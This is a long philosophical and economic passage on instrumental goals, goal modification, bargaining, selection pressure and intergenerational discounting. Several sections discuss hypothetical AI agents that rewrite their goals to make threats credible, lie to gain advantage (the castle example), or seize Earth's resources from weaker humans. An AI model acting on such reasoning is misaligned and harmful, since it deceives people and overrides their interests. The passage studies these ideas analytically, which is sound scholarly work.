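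In the boundary example, let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a raider for a cooperator and gets raided. In all other cases both sides raid. The constrained maximiser then does better on average if

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

When half of all agents are constrained maximisers, they do better than raiders only if p is more than 2.5 times q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, constrained maximisers average 1.85 units and raiders average 1.2. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, constrained maximisers average 1.4 units and raiders average 1.8.

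Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed because he thought it could be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. The effectiveness rule fits Parfit's view better. Under this rule, an agent should become trustworthy when that helps it achieve its goals, but once the other agent has committed itself to respecting the boundary, it should raid unless something stops it.

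### How patience changes repeated games

If the agents meet every year, the prospect of retaliation may hold them back. Suppose each respects the boundary until the other raids, and then raids every year. An agent that keeps the peace gets 3 units a year. One that raids gets 5 units once and 1 unit a year afterwards. In an endless series, peace is at least as good if

3/(1 − β) ≥ 5 + β/(1 − β), or equivalently β ≥ 1/2.

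An undiscounted agent also prefers peace by the overtaking criterion, because its running totals under peace are 3, 6, 9, …, which exceed the alternative's 5, 6, 7, … from the third term on.

The agreement also lasts only if the agents expect to keep meeting. If there is only a 0.4 chance each year that they will meet again, an undiscounted agent treats the game as though β were 0.4, and raids. If the agents know which year is the last, they have no reason to cooperate, however much weight they give to later years. Both will raid in the last year, so neither has a reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. For an agent acting alone, by contrast, a last year helped to guarantee a best plan.

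Patience also doesn't make cooperation the only stable result. If the other agent always raids, respecting the boundary yields 0 units a year instead of 1, so two agents that always raid have no reason to change. Some unequal arrangements are stable too. If the gold agent raids every other year and the tree agent never does, the gold agent averages 4 units a year and the tree agent 1.5. The tree agent still does better than it would if both raided every year, so if it is patient it may accept this indefinitely. These other stable results are a reason to doubt the proposal, made in a comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, that cooperation is a "convergent value" and even a moral truth if an agent's whole environment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

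### Changing goals to make a deal

An agent that can rewrite its own goals has another way to make its promises believable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a machine that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the machine gains nothing more by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she treats it badly. If the machine visibly changes its goals so that it hates to break promises, she can trust it, and it does better even by its old goals.

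Bostrom listed keeping one's final goals among the common means, with an exception for agents that could get better deals by changing them. Miller and colleagues expect this exception to matter often. They say an agent will usually have reason to change its goals if it expects the change to serve its current goals, cares how others treat it and can let others see at least part of what it wants. An agent far more powerful than all the others has no such reason. A good reputation could sometimes get an agent the same treatment without a change of goals, but reputation is less of a restraint on agents that can rewrite themselves, because one that cheats can win back trust by rewriting itself again.

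The changes need not make agents kinder or more honest. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, suggested that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even at great harm to itself, to deter attackers. In another example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that changes itself to hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But if both agents make this change, they cannot agree and both get nothing.

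Miller and colleagues also describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. An owner known never to lie will announce that a strong castle is strong, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak. If the owner loses 100 units when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, the honest owner expects to lose 50. An owner known to be willing to lie loses only 10, because the attacker never learns whether the castle is strong.

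Compromise can also lead an agent far from its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and change their goals so that both value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If war would leave 20 of each product and surrender would yield 200 thumbtacks, surrender is better by their shared goal. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips, although it approved of each change at the time.

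The agent could have protected itself by agreeing to the alliance only on condition that every later change also served its original goal. But an ally that valued thumbtacks would then trust it less. Miller and colleagues add that agents would worry about hidden programs that restore old goals, and would use resources to look for them.

### Parties too weak to bargain

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their model that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants. Suppose a strong agent can get 6 units of resources from a weaker neighbour by trade, or seize 10 units by force and use up 1 in the attack. It will attack, because it gains 9. If the neighbour could destroy half of the 10 units during the attack, the strong agent would gain only 4 by force, so it would trade. The neighbour is protected by its power to resist or withhold something,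 and loses that protection when the strong agent can get the same things without its help.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser's argument holds for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but a machine with an overwhelming advantage would have no need to trade. Some writers have suggested that such a machine would leave people alone because there are far more resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that it could take those resources and the Earth's as well. They cite an estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy. The machine would leave this energy alone only if collecting it was not worth the trouble or if it cared about what was there.

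Moral philosophers had noticed the problem long before. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist people or make people feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Excluding the unborn is particularly awkward for an ethic that gives all times equal weight, because an agent could care as much about its own goals for the distant future as about today's and still have no reason to bargain with the people who will be alive then.

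A strong agent might treat weaker ones well in case it later meets an equal. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine expecting to meet others elsewhere in the universe might consider what its treatment of life on Earth would reveal about its goals. Suppose sparing a weak neighbour means giving up 3 units, and harming it would lose the agent 1,000 units of cooperation if it met an equal in 500 years. An undiscounted agent spares the neighbour if the chance of such a meeting is above 0.3 per cent. An agent with β = 0.9 does not spare it, because it gives almost no weight to units lost so far in the future. So patience can help the weak, but only if the strong agent thinks it may meet an equal that would learn how it had treated them and care.

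### Which agents would competition favour?

Even if agents never reach an agreement, competition might leave only those that behave alike. Suppose a patient agent's resources double every period, while an impatient agent consumes so much that its resources grow by only half each period. If both start with one unit, after ten periods the patient agent has 1,024 units and the impatient one has about 58. After twenty periods, the patient agent has 99.7 per cent of their combined resources.

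This favours agents that wait, not only those with undiscounted goals. An agent with β = 0.9 also waits, so it does as well here as an agent with β = 1, whatever each eventually wants.

Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to space in a post that *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates to 17 September 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising the universe at about the same time. One wants to create happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. The first can spread almost as fast if it waits until it has reached the most distant accessible galaxies before it starts creating happy lives there. Shulman suggested that carrying the extra instructions might slow its probes by one part in a trillion, leaving them about a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

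That figure is only illustrative. Shulman acknowledged that in an endless universe even this tiny disadvantage would eventually be decisive, but he thought it wouldn't be in ours, because cosmic expansion puts all but a finite region out of reach. Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share, but said waiting would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person with that much patience. Another commenter thought defending the colonised galaxies might use up the resources meant for happy lives.

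If Shulman is right, competition does not have to eliminate good values, but it does not favour them either. A civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with suffering could spread just as quickly and wait just as long before changing its behaviour.

Miller and colleagues expect competition to affect goals more strongly when many agents with the same technology are struggling to survive and even a slight disadvantage is fatal. Each agent would give more and more weight to whatever made others treat it well, until almost nothing of its original goal was left. They compare this to a starving city where a wizard offers to save the 70 per cent of people who injure themselves most. The residents compete until even the survivors are close to death. They could avoid this by agreeing to limit their injuries. The agents could also agree to keep part of their original goals, but each would be tempted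 to cheat.

Even these agents might not end up with the same goal. Suppose that when an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gets 10 units and the passive one gets nothing. Two passive agents get 5 each, and two aggressive agents lose 5 each. Passive agents then do better when more than half of the population is aggressive, and aggressive agents do better when less than half is. The population settles at half of each, so competition does not lead all the agents to behave the same way.

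*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post from 2026, makes the bolder claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser, though possible, would probably not last. The post is about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. As its understanding of physics changed, a paperclip maximiser would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, and it might lose to rivals that valued intelligence and open options for their own sake.

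Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, not which would survive competition. Miller and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the thesis, in which almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong version, in which almost any combination is possible in every environment. Competition could be evidence against the strong version without affecting the weak one.

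Commenters also objected to the prediction itself. One pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Another argued that thinking uses energy, so when energy is limited, selection may favour simple machines that do little except copy themselves. Defenders replied that intelligent agents can also find new sources of energy, as human history suggests. The post doesn't estimate how great a disadvantage the paperclip maximiser would have, and a disadvantage as small as Shulman's one part in a trillion might never matter. The post also concedes that an agent with a pointless goal might need to win only once, by disabling all its rivals, but predicts that keeping control would still require a great deal of intelligence.

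None of this would show that the winning goals were right. The post does not promise a future that is good for people. One critic pointed out that anyone who treated the result of selection as good would have to welcome a universe full of mindless replicators if they won. Smallpox, for example, spread among people for centuries, but that gave nobody a reason to help it.

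## Should means that serve every goal be adopted as ends?

Under the common-end rule, agents that find energy, knowledge or security useful start wanting them for their own sake. Roko had recommended this several times in comments on Yudkowsky's posts, and Yudkowsky replied in detail in *Invisible Frameworks*, published on 22 August 2008.

### Which means would qualify?

Roko called his values "universal". But for any act, some possible mind will object, so Yudkowsky considered what a large majority of minds would do. He allowed that they might press a button marked "Give me free energy". To show that most minds would press it, someone must first decide how to weight the minds and how to sort acts into kinds.

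Suppose a survey covers 100 agents, of which 25 have reason to travel north, 25 south, 25 east and 25 west. All 100 then support "travel", but only 25 support "travel north". Someone has to choose the agents and the categories before the survey starts, so its result cannot justify those choices.

The word "me" on the energy button is another problem. In *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, a later discussion of the post, a commenter who wants to maximise happiness imagines a button that gives energy to the commenter's future self. A happiness minimiser would refuse to press it, because the energy would be used to make people happy. Another commenter replies with an example in which an agent sets switch A now, someone sets switch B later, and the amount of happiness depends on both.

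| | B left alone | B flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A left alone | 1 | −1 |
| A flipped | 3 | −3 |

If each agent will control both switches, the maximiser and the minimiser both flip A. The maximiser then leaves B alone and gets 3 units of happiness, while the minimiser flips B and gets −3. But if a maximiser will control B, the minimiser leaves A alone, because it prefers 1 unit of happiness to 3.

The common-end rule therefore has to specify whose energy or power an agent should value. If each agent values its own, the agents still want different worlds, like the suffering and pleasure agents that both said "I should hold the resources". If every agent values energy regardless of who holds it, they have adopted an end that the survey did not find, since the minimiser never wanted the maximiser to have any.

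Yudkowsky also thought Roko had picked examples that people happen to like. Nearly every intelligent agent finds it useful to get from place to place, so by the same reasoning "drive a car" should become an end just as much as "creativity". He suspected that Roko would feel uneasy about driving and then look for a reason to exclude it, when Roko should have applied a procedure written down in advance.

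This is a fair criticism of Roko's list, but Roko could have kept the rule by accepting whatever the survey produced. He might then have had to add travel and weapons, and perhaps drop creativity, which is no use to an agent that already knows the best way to reach its goal. That list would be less arbitrary, but few transhumanists would want to adopt its items as ends.

### Counting the same benefit twice

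Yudkowsky had described instrumental value in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* as a shortcut for planning. If getting into the car usually leads to chocolate from the supermarket, an agent can start by working out how to get into the car. The agent should drop the shortcut when the connection fails, as it would if getting into the car meant ripping off its door with a steam shovel.

Yudkowsky objected that the common-end rule makes agents lose their purposes and count expected utility twice. Suppose an agent has ten hours and values only eating, at 1 unit an hour. It can order food, wait at home for 48 minutes and eat for 9.2 hours, or drive for an hour to a restaurant and eat for nine. Now suppose it also values each hour of travel as an end.

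| Plan | Travel worth 0 | Travel worth 0.5 | Travel worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order food | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Drive for an hour, then eat | 9 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Drive for ten hours | 0 | 5 | 15 |

When an hour of travel is worth 1.5 units and an hour of eating is worth 1, the agent always gains by replacing eating with driving. It therefore drives for all ten hours and spends none on its original goal of eating.

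A smaller value does less damage but can still change the agent's choice. At 0.5, the agent drives to the restaurant and eats for 12 minutes less than it could have at home. The nine hours of eating already include the drive's full benefit, so the extra 0.5 counts it a second time.

Roko wanted people to get all their final goals from the survey, so his version would give eating no final value. An agent that followed it would count nothing twice, but it would drive all day as soon as travel had any value. Yudkowsky pictured such an agent flying starships around with no destination.

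Yudkowsky (2007), in *Lost Purposes*, argues that people rarely make this mistake with their own plans. Someone who drives to the supermarket for chocolate and finds none doesn't keep opening and closing the car door. Purposes are easier to lose in large organisations. One Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and another reported pieces of cut leather as shoes. The factory managers need not have wanted tiny shoes for their own sake. They wanted to meet the quota, and their superiors wanted to report success.

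A defender could reply that planning takes effort, so an agent may do better by its own goal if it treats some means as ends instead of calculating each time whether they help. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to learn something. Learning gains the agent 1 unit in 95 cases and loses it 1 unit in the other 5. Checking a case first takes 0.2 units. An agent that always learns gets 90 units, and one that checks every case and skips the 5 harmful ones gets 75.

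But if conditions change so that only half the chances are useful, the agent that always learns gets nothing and the one that checks gets 30. The defence therefore supports a habit that the agent can drop when it stops serving the original goal, which is a more careful way of following the common-means rule.

### Who would be persuaded?

The rule also needs to give agents a reason to care what other agents find useful. Yudkowsky argued that "most agents do X" persuades only those who already care whether a goal is universal. A paperclip maximiser can agree that most agents find travel useful and still want only paperclips.

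Yudkowsky compared Roko to the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures that care about sorting pebbles into heaps whose size is a prime number. For a Pebblesorter, "13 and 7!" is a powerful argument against a heap of 91, because 13 times 7 is 91. Whether 91 is prime has the same answer everywhere, but a human can still ask why prime heaps matter. Yudkowsky thought that Roko could easily see this about the Pebblesorters but had not thought to ask why it matters whether a means is universal.

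"Objective" can mean that a question has one correct answer whoever asks it, or that an argument would move every possible mind, and the two meanings are easy to confuse here. "How many agents do X?" has one correct answer once someone has fixed the weights and categories, but so does "How much health is there in this region?" once someone has defined health. Roko's values were therefore no more objective than the items on Frankena's list, and neither set of values would move every possible mind.

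In the comments, Roko restated the argument he thought Yudkowsky was making:

1. A moral theory is objectively right only if every possible computer program would agree with it.
2. Some possible program answers "I disagree" to everything.
3. Therefore no moral theory is objectively right.

Roko rejected the definition in step 1. He thought other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", could pick out certain values as special. Another commenter made a similar point by saying that a broken calculator does not disprove mathematics.

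This is a good reply to the argument as Roko stated it, since arithmetic would fail the test too. But Yudkowsky did not rely on step 1. He thought some things are right even though many possible minds don't care about them. Roko still had to explain why being useful to most agents makes something worth wanting. A calculator that adds wrongly will mispredict how many pebbles two heaps contain together, but a paperclip maximiser can fail to value travel for its own sake without getting any fact wrong.

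Two other commenters worried that the rule was circular. One asked what happens if agents base their morality on the judgements of other agents who do the same. The other considered a definition on which an act is moral if most agents who accept that definition judge it moral. A population could then agree that torture is moral, and each member would be right by the definition.

Roko's survey can avoid this because it asks what agents find useful, not what they think is moral. But it has to use the goals that agents had before they adopted the rule. Once they all wanted resources and knowledge for their own sake, a second survey would mostly reflect their new goals.

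Roko also repeated that he did not intend the idea to set the goals of a powerful machine. He preferred Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" for that purpose, which roughly means what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He thought a formal philosophy of transhumanism might matter if technology transformed the world gradually, without artificial intelligence as the main cause. But the objections to a machine following the rule would also apply to a person following it.

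After long thought, Roko wrote that Yudkowsky's criticism was "largely correct". He accepted that finding universality compelling is itself a preference about values that people can reject. He now called the concept of objective morality nonsense. He thought the idea of "objectively canonical" values could probably be saved, but asked who would care, apart from Hollerith. He still considered the work useful because it made precise a common theme in transhumanist thought, which he called "techno-worship". Yudkowsky's criticism therefore applied to that theme too.

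Roko's concession allows an agent to want knowledge for its own sake. No argument for happiness would persuade every possible mind either, yet people who want happiness are not making a mistake. He gave up the claim that the usefulness of such values gives everyone else a reason to adopt them.

### Means that become parts of an end

People often come to love things that were once only useful to them. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, but he accepted that people want virtue, money, power and fame for their own sake. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than any heap of glittering pebbles. People learn to associate it with what it buys, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desires for other things fade.

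Mill's explanation was that money has become part of such a person's happiness, so having it makes them happy and failing to get it makes them unhappy. He thought life would be poor without acquired desires like this, because they can last longer and fill more of a person's life than the primitive pleasures.

This is a good precedent for turning means into ends, but Mill sets a limit that the common-end rule lacks. He approves of the love of money, power and fame only as long as it doesn't harm the general happiness more than it helps. He recommends the love of virtue without limit, because nothing does more to make a person a blessing to others. He also wants the will to do right to become a habit that no longer depends on pleasure, so that people can rely on one another and on themselves.

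In each case Mill judges the new end by its effect on happiness. Someone who followed Roko's rule would have replaced their original ends with the shared means, so they would have no similar way to tell when the love of power had gone too far. Money and power, which Mill trusted less than virtue, are also the things on his list most like the means that nearly all agents share.

In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) complained that Mill had "broken down the distinction between means and ends". He argued that if money is only a means to pleasure, wanting it for its own sake does not make the coins part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Moore also thought Mill had confused what people desire with what is desirable.

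Mill's defenders could say that the enjoyment of having money is part of happiness, even though the money itself is not. On this view, the miser's hoard is still a means to his enjoyment, which is the end. Moore's distinction also counts against Roko, whose survey could show at most what agents would want as a means.

### Choosing an end for a reason

The philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that people can have reasons to adopt a new final goal, because the reasons for choosing an end are distinct from the reasons for pursuing it. In his view, the objection that any such reason must come from a further goal, which would make the new goal only a means, confuses the two.

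His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but does not know which one. She decides to become a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her aim of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to another end. That aim explains why she chose surgery, but it need not be why she continues to pursue it.

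Schmidtz gives a similar example about himself. Loving to write may have helped him get a job at a research university, and he may have begun to develop the taste knowing that it would help. But he need not stop wanting to write when he retires.

This weakens the charge of lost purpose. If Kate had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But surgery doesn't become pointless when she stops looking for a career, because finding surgery ended the search. Likewise, someone who came to love science after taking it up to get a job has not made the mistake of the person who opens car doors for no reason.

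However, the example does not favour shared means over other ends. Kate could have settled on music or farming, and she used ends she already had to help her choose. Schmidtz thinks unchosen ends, such as survival and being good at what one does, provide a fairly stable background for these choices. People simply have such ends, and need a reason to give them up.

Survival and competence look like common means that people already value for their own sake, so the common-end rule seems more natural for humans than for paperclip maximisers. But Kate cannot work out what to be competent at from her desire to be competent alone, so she still needs a more specific goal, such as surgery.

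An agent that already has a goal also differs from the teenage Kate, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if it adopts a different one. The exceptions, such as Miller and colleagues' bargaining cases, depend on the agent's circumstances, so they don't give every agent a reason to replace its goal.

### Intelligence as its own end

In blog posts during the 2010s, including *Against Orthogonality*, the philosopher Nick Land made the bolder argument that every final goal in nature began as a means and then outgrew its purpose. Hunger, for example, kept people's ancestors alive long enough to have children, but people now enjoy food for its own sake. Land thought the drives that Omohundro described were the only real purposes. He regarded self-improving intelligence as an end that needs no goal outside itself, because the agent uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

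How an end arose does not show whether anyone should have it. If starting as a means were a reason to adopt something as an end, it would support gluttony and the love of money as much as intelligence. Land also expected minds that pursue intelligence to outcompete all others, but even if he was right, their success would not make their goal worth adopting.

Land rejected the orthogonality thesis, which Stuart Armstrong defends in a slightly narrower form in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong argues that its critics must claim that, for some goal, no efficient agent with that goal could exist, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one, with vast resources and every incentive to succeed. He finds this extraordinarily hard to believe. If he is right, a brilliant mind can have a final goal that has nothing to do with intelligence.

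Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in many situations. So an agent that wants only intelligence wants to become ever better at achieving goals, most of which it will never have. This is coherent, just as someone can want to be strong without wanting to lift anything in particular. But it is hard to see why an agent that has other goals should adopt intelligence as an end.

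Land also imagined a pill that would make someone far more intelligent but might change their values in ways they could not predict. He thought that anyone who refused it must trust something else more than intelligence as a guide to what to do.

Suppose the pill would let an agent that wants gold mine ten times as much, but only if it still wanted gold afterwards. If it lost that goal, it would mine none. The agent should then take the pill if its chance of keeping the goal is above 10 per cent, and refuse if it is sure to lose the goal. Land could describe this as trusting gold more than intelligence, and the agent could readily agree.

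A commenter under *Invisible Frameworks* expected conscious machines to converge for a different reason. They would examine themselves, as people do in Buddhist meditation, see that their goals were arbitrary, and settle on something like goal system zero. But an agent that dropped all its goals because they were arbitrary would have the same reason to drop goal system zero.

### When an agent does not know its goal

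Land's pill is more attractive to a person who is unsure what they ultimately want and hopes to find out by thinking better. According to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, most people are in this position. Someone may say they want to ban guns to reduce crime, then realise they want less crime only because they care about people's lives and happiness. People can discover their final values only by a kind of "cognitive archaeology", which often goes wrong.

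Uncertainty about its goal gives an agent a good reason to pursue shared means, as Forste and the young Yudkowsky both saw. Suppose an agent has ten units of resources, each of which it can turn into one unit of gold or trees, and thinks its true goal is equally likely to be either. If it turns everything into gold at once, it has an even chance of getting 10 units of satisfaction or none, so its expected satisfaction is 5.

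Now suppose it can wait a year, which uses up one unit of resources but gives it a chance q of discovering its goal. If it succeeds, it gets 9 units of satisfaction. If it fails, it has to guess and expects 4.5. Waiting is better if

9q + 4.5(1 − q) > 5,

which requires q to be above about 0.11. If waiting used up nothing, an undiscounted agent would wait for even the smallest chance of learning more, while an agent with β = 0.9 would again need a chance of about 0.11.

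Once the agent learns that it wants gold, it no longer has a reason to hold on to its resources. If it has followed the common-means rule, it makes 9 units of gold, but if it has adopted resources as its final goal, it keeps all 9 units of resources and makes no gold or trees. The argument also gives the agent no reason to wait if it knows that it will never discover its goal. It should then act on its best guess, since saving would only postpone the same decision.

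Even while the agent is unsure of its goal, a common means may harm some of the goals it might have. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the agent's goal is gold, in which case a mine would be worth 4 units. There is a 0.3 probability that its goal is to leave the valley untouched, in which case the mine would permanently destroy 10 units. Mining gains an expected 2.8 units and loses an expected 3, so the agent should leave the valley alone until it knows more.

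A defender might add that one of the shared means could be the true final goal. If there is a 10 per cent chance that knowledge matters for its own sake, an agent trying to get its values right should perhaps already give it some weight as an end. But the usefulness of knowledge is not evidence that it matters for its own sake. Energy is useful for almost everything, yet hardly anyone thinks it has value in itself.

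John Rawls used a similar uncertainty in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), without making shared means into ends. He imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own aims in life. They would still want what he called primary goods, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, because these are useful for almost any plan of life. Armstrong notes that the shared aims of artificial agents closely resemble these goods. He adds that a machine gathering power and resources would stop if it found a better way to achieve its goal.

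Rawls used primary goods to compare people's shares and to decide whether their institutions treat them justly. Once people know what they want, they can use their shares to farm, pray or study the stars, and nobody has to regard income as the point of life. He also noted that people need not accept a larger share if they don't want it, and he thought that wealth beyond a certain point was more likely to hinder people than help them.

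Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods do not serve all ways of life equally well. Wealth, for instance, helps someone who wants to build a business more than someone who wants to live simply among people who share their faith. This is a problem for Rawls, who wanted a fair way to compare people with different aims. It would be worse for the common-end rule, which would require the believer to give up the simple life and want the wealth instead.

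## What would the rule demand of people and societies?

Unlike the common-end rule, the effectiveness rule lets people keep their own goals. But if they weigh all times equally, they may have to live poorly now so that they or others can achieve more later. Economists have calculated how large this sacrifice would be for a society that wants to maximise the well-being of all its generations.

### How much should a society save?

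Suppose a society's capital, including its skills and machines, yields a fixed return r each year. The society saves a share s of its output and consumes the rest. Its savings become new capital, so capital, output and consumption all grow at the rate g = s × r. With r = 4 per cent, a society that saves half its output grows by 2 per cent a year.

On the best plan, if there is one, the society cannot gain by moving a pound from consumption to saving or back. The Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, expresses this condition. (Here δ is again pure time preference, and η is how fast extra consumption loses its value.) Replacing g with s × r and solving for s gives the best share to save:

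s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

| Pure time preference, with r = 4 per cent | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No best plan | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1 per cent a year | 97.5% | 49% | 32.5% |
| 1 per cent a year | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 3 per cent a year | 25% | 12.5% | 8% |

Without pure time preference, the formula gives a saving rate of 1/η, whatever the return on capital. That rate is 100 per cent at η = 1, so the society would never consume anything, which is the worst plan of all. As with the cake that never goes stale, for every plan that includes some consumption there is a better one.

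The economist Partha Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, used this model to criticise Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1. With a 4 per cent return, these values require a society to save 97.5 per cent of its output, while Britain was saving about 15 per cent. Dasgupta called the result "patently absurd". According to Kathryn Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Martin Weitzman also found the implied saving rates too high, but he was judging them as a description of how people behave.

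A society that saved 97.5 per cent of its income would at first consume one thirty-fourth as much as an equally rich neighbour that saved 15 per cent. Its consumption would take about 107 years to catch up. After that its lead would grow every year, which is why it has the higher total when future years are barely discounted.

The dispute also affected climate policy. Stern recommended spending about 1 per cent of the world's output each year on strong, immediate action. William Nordhaus, who used the same η but a δ of 3 per cent, recommended controls that began gently and tightened over decades. Nordhaus estimated the harm from an extra ton of carbon at about $13, and Stern estimated it at about $310. Nordhaus's model gave about $150 when run with Stern's δ. Dasgupta concluded that Stern's case for urgency came mainly from his ethical assumptions, not from new facts about the climate.

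Stern replied that the 97 per cent saving rate came from a very artificial model. Brad DeLong, another economist, objected that it left out technological progress that happens without investment. These objections matter, because the return on capital in the model never falls, however much a society saves. In a standard alternative, returns do fall as capital accumulates, and outside progress raises output by g a year. If capital earns a share α of national income and loses a fraction d of its value each year, the best saving rate in the long run is

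s = α(g + d)/(r + d).

With α = 0.3, d = 5 per cent, growth of 1.3 per cent and Stern's values for δ and η, r is 1.4 per cent and the society should save about 30 per cent. With δ = 0 and η = 1, it should save exactly 30 per cent. So giving all times equal weight doesn't always require extreme saving.

Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, defended the simpler model on the grounds that it counts every kind of capital, including knowledge, health and natural resources, and so leaves no growth to be explained by progress from outside the model. He also argued that stark models are the best test of ethical assumptions, since nobody can see which assumption produces the results of a huge computer simulation. This is a good reason to worry about η = 1. But the comparison with Britain's 15 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because national accounts treat most spending on education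 and health as consumption, while Dasgupta's model treats some of it as saving.

### Can morality ask this much of one generation?

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, described an investment that only the first generation can make. Each unit that generation gives up brings every later generation a small benefit. The first generation's loss is finite, but infinitely many generations benefit, so without time preference any sacrifice is worthwhile and a larger one is always better.

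Arrow argued that a sound set of preferences should give acceptable answers about any physically possible choice, even if no real investment is like this. He then considered the ordinary case in which every generation can invest. Estimates put η at 1.5 or less, so without time preference each generation should save at least two thirds of its income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that pure time preference must be positive. He tentatively suggested 1 per cent a year.

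That remedy is weaker than it seems. With δ = 1 per cent, η = 1.5 and a return of 4 per cent, the formula still requires a society to save half its output. Bringing saving down to 15 per cent would require a δ of 3.1 per cent, which would give people born a century from now about a twentieth of the weight of people alive today.

Arrow accepted that morality asks each generation to treat all generations alike, but he denied that people must always comply in full. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he held that people also have obligations to themselves. He quoted the first-century rabbi Hillel, who asked, "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" In his view, a generation may therefore give its own well-being extra weight, as long as it treats all later generations equally.

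Each generation must then predict what its successors will do with what it leaves them, since they will favour themselves too. Arrow points out that the outcome can look like ordinary discounting. Suppose generations last thirty years, the return is 4 per cent a year, η is 2, and each generation gives every later generation half the weight it gives itself. If it expects its successors to do the same, its best policy is to invest about 48 per cent of the wealth it inherits, compared with 56 per cent if it weighed all generations equally. A society with a pure time preference of about 1 per cent a year would invest the same amount, even though no generation in the example cares more about its grandchildren than about its great-grandchildren.

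Rawls shared Arrow's worry but rejected his solution. In *A Theory of Justice* he objected that maximising total well-being could demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the sake of much richer ones. But he saw no justification for caring less about people because they live later. He thought a theory that needs time preference to avoid bad results probably has the wrong starting assumptions.

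Rawls proposed that people choose a principle of saving without knowing which generation they belong to. They would ask how much they could fairly expect from the generation before them, and accept the same duty to the next. Poor societies would save little and richer ones more, and once a society had secured just institutions, it would no longer have to add to its wealth. Rawls keeps equal concern for all times but gives up maximising. An agent that follows the effectiveness rule can't adopt his principle unless fairness between generations is part of its goal.

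Mogensen considers whether his discount for kinship would reduce the demand. Such a discount need not imply that remote descendants have a lower moral status, just as a man can care more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. But Mogensen limits this partiality by arguing that if we would not let one living person's interests outweigh those of a large number of living strangers, we should not let them outweigh those of the same number of distant descendants. He finds it plausible that the weight given to any future person should never fall below 1/500.

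If the weight halved every thirty years, it would reach that floor after about 270 years and then stay there. A permanent benefit of 1 unit a year would eventually outweigh a sacrifice of 1,000 units, though it might take half a million years. A constant discount rate of 1.5 per cent would instead lower the weight to about 1/1,710 after 500 years and 1/3,000,000 after 1,000. Mogensen concludes that partiality does not rule out very great sacrifices, and that perhaps people should accept them.

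He also distinguishes the partiality that morality requires from the greater partiality it allows. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of giving the money to children in extreme poverty, but they don't have to. Likewise, a generation may put its own welfare first, but it may also give more. The effectiveness rule contains no such permission, because it requires an agent to do whatever best achieves its goal.

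### Is η the right thing to correct?

Dasgupta agrees with Stern that δ should be close to zero, but would raise η to between 2 and 4. With δ = 0.1 per cent and a 4 per cent return, η = 4 lowers the saving rate to about 24 per cent. Nordhaus's values, δ = 3 per cent and η = 1, give almost the same rate, 25 per cent. As long as people are growing richer, raising either δ or η reduces the sacrifice required of the present generation.

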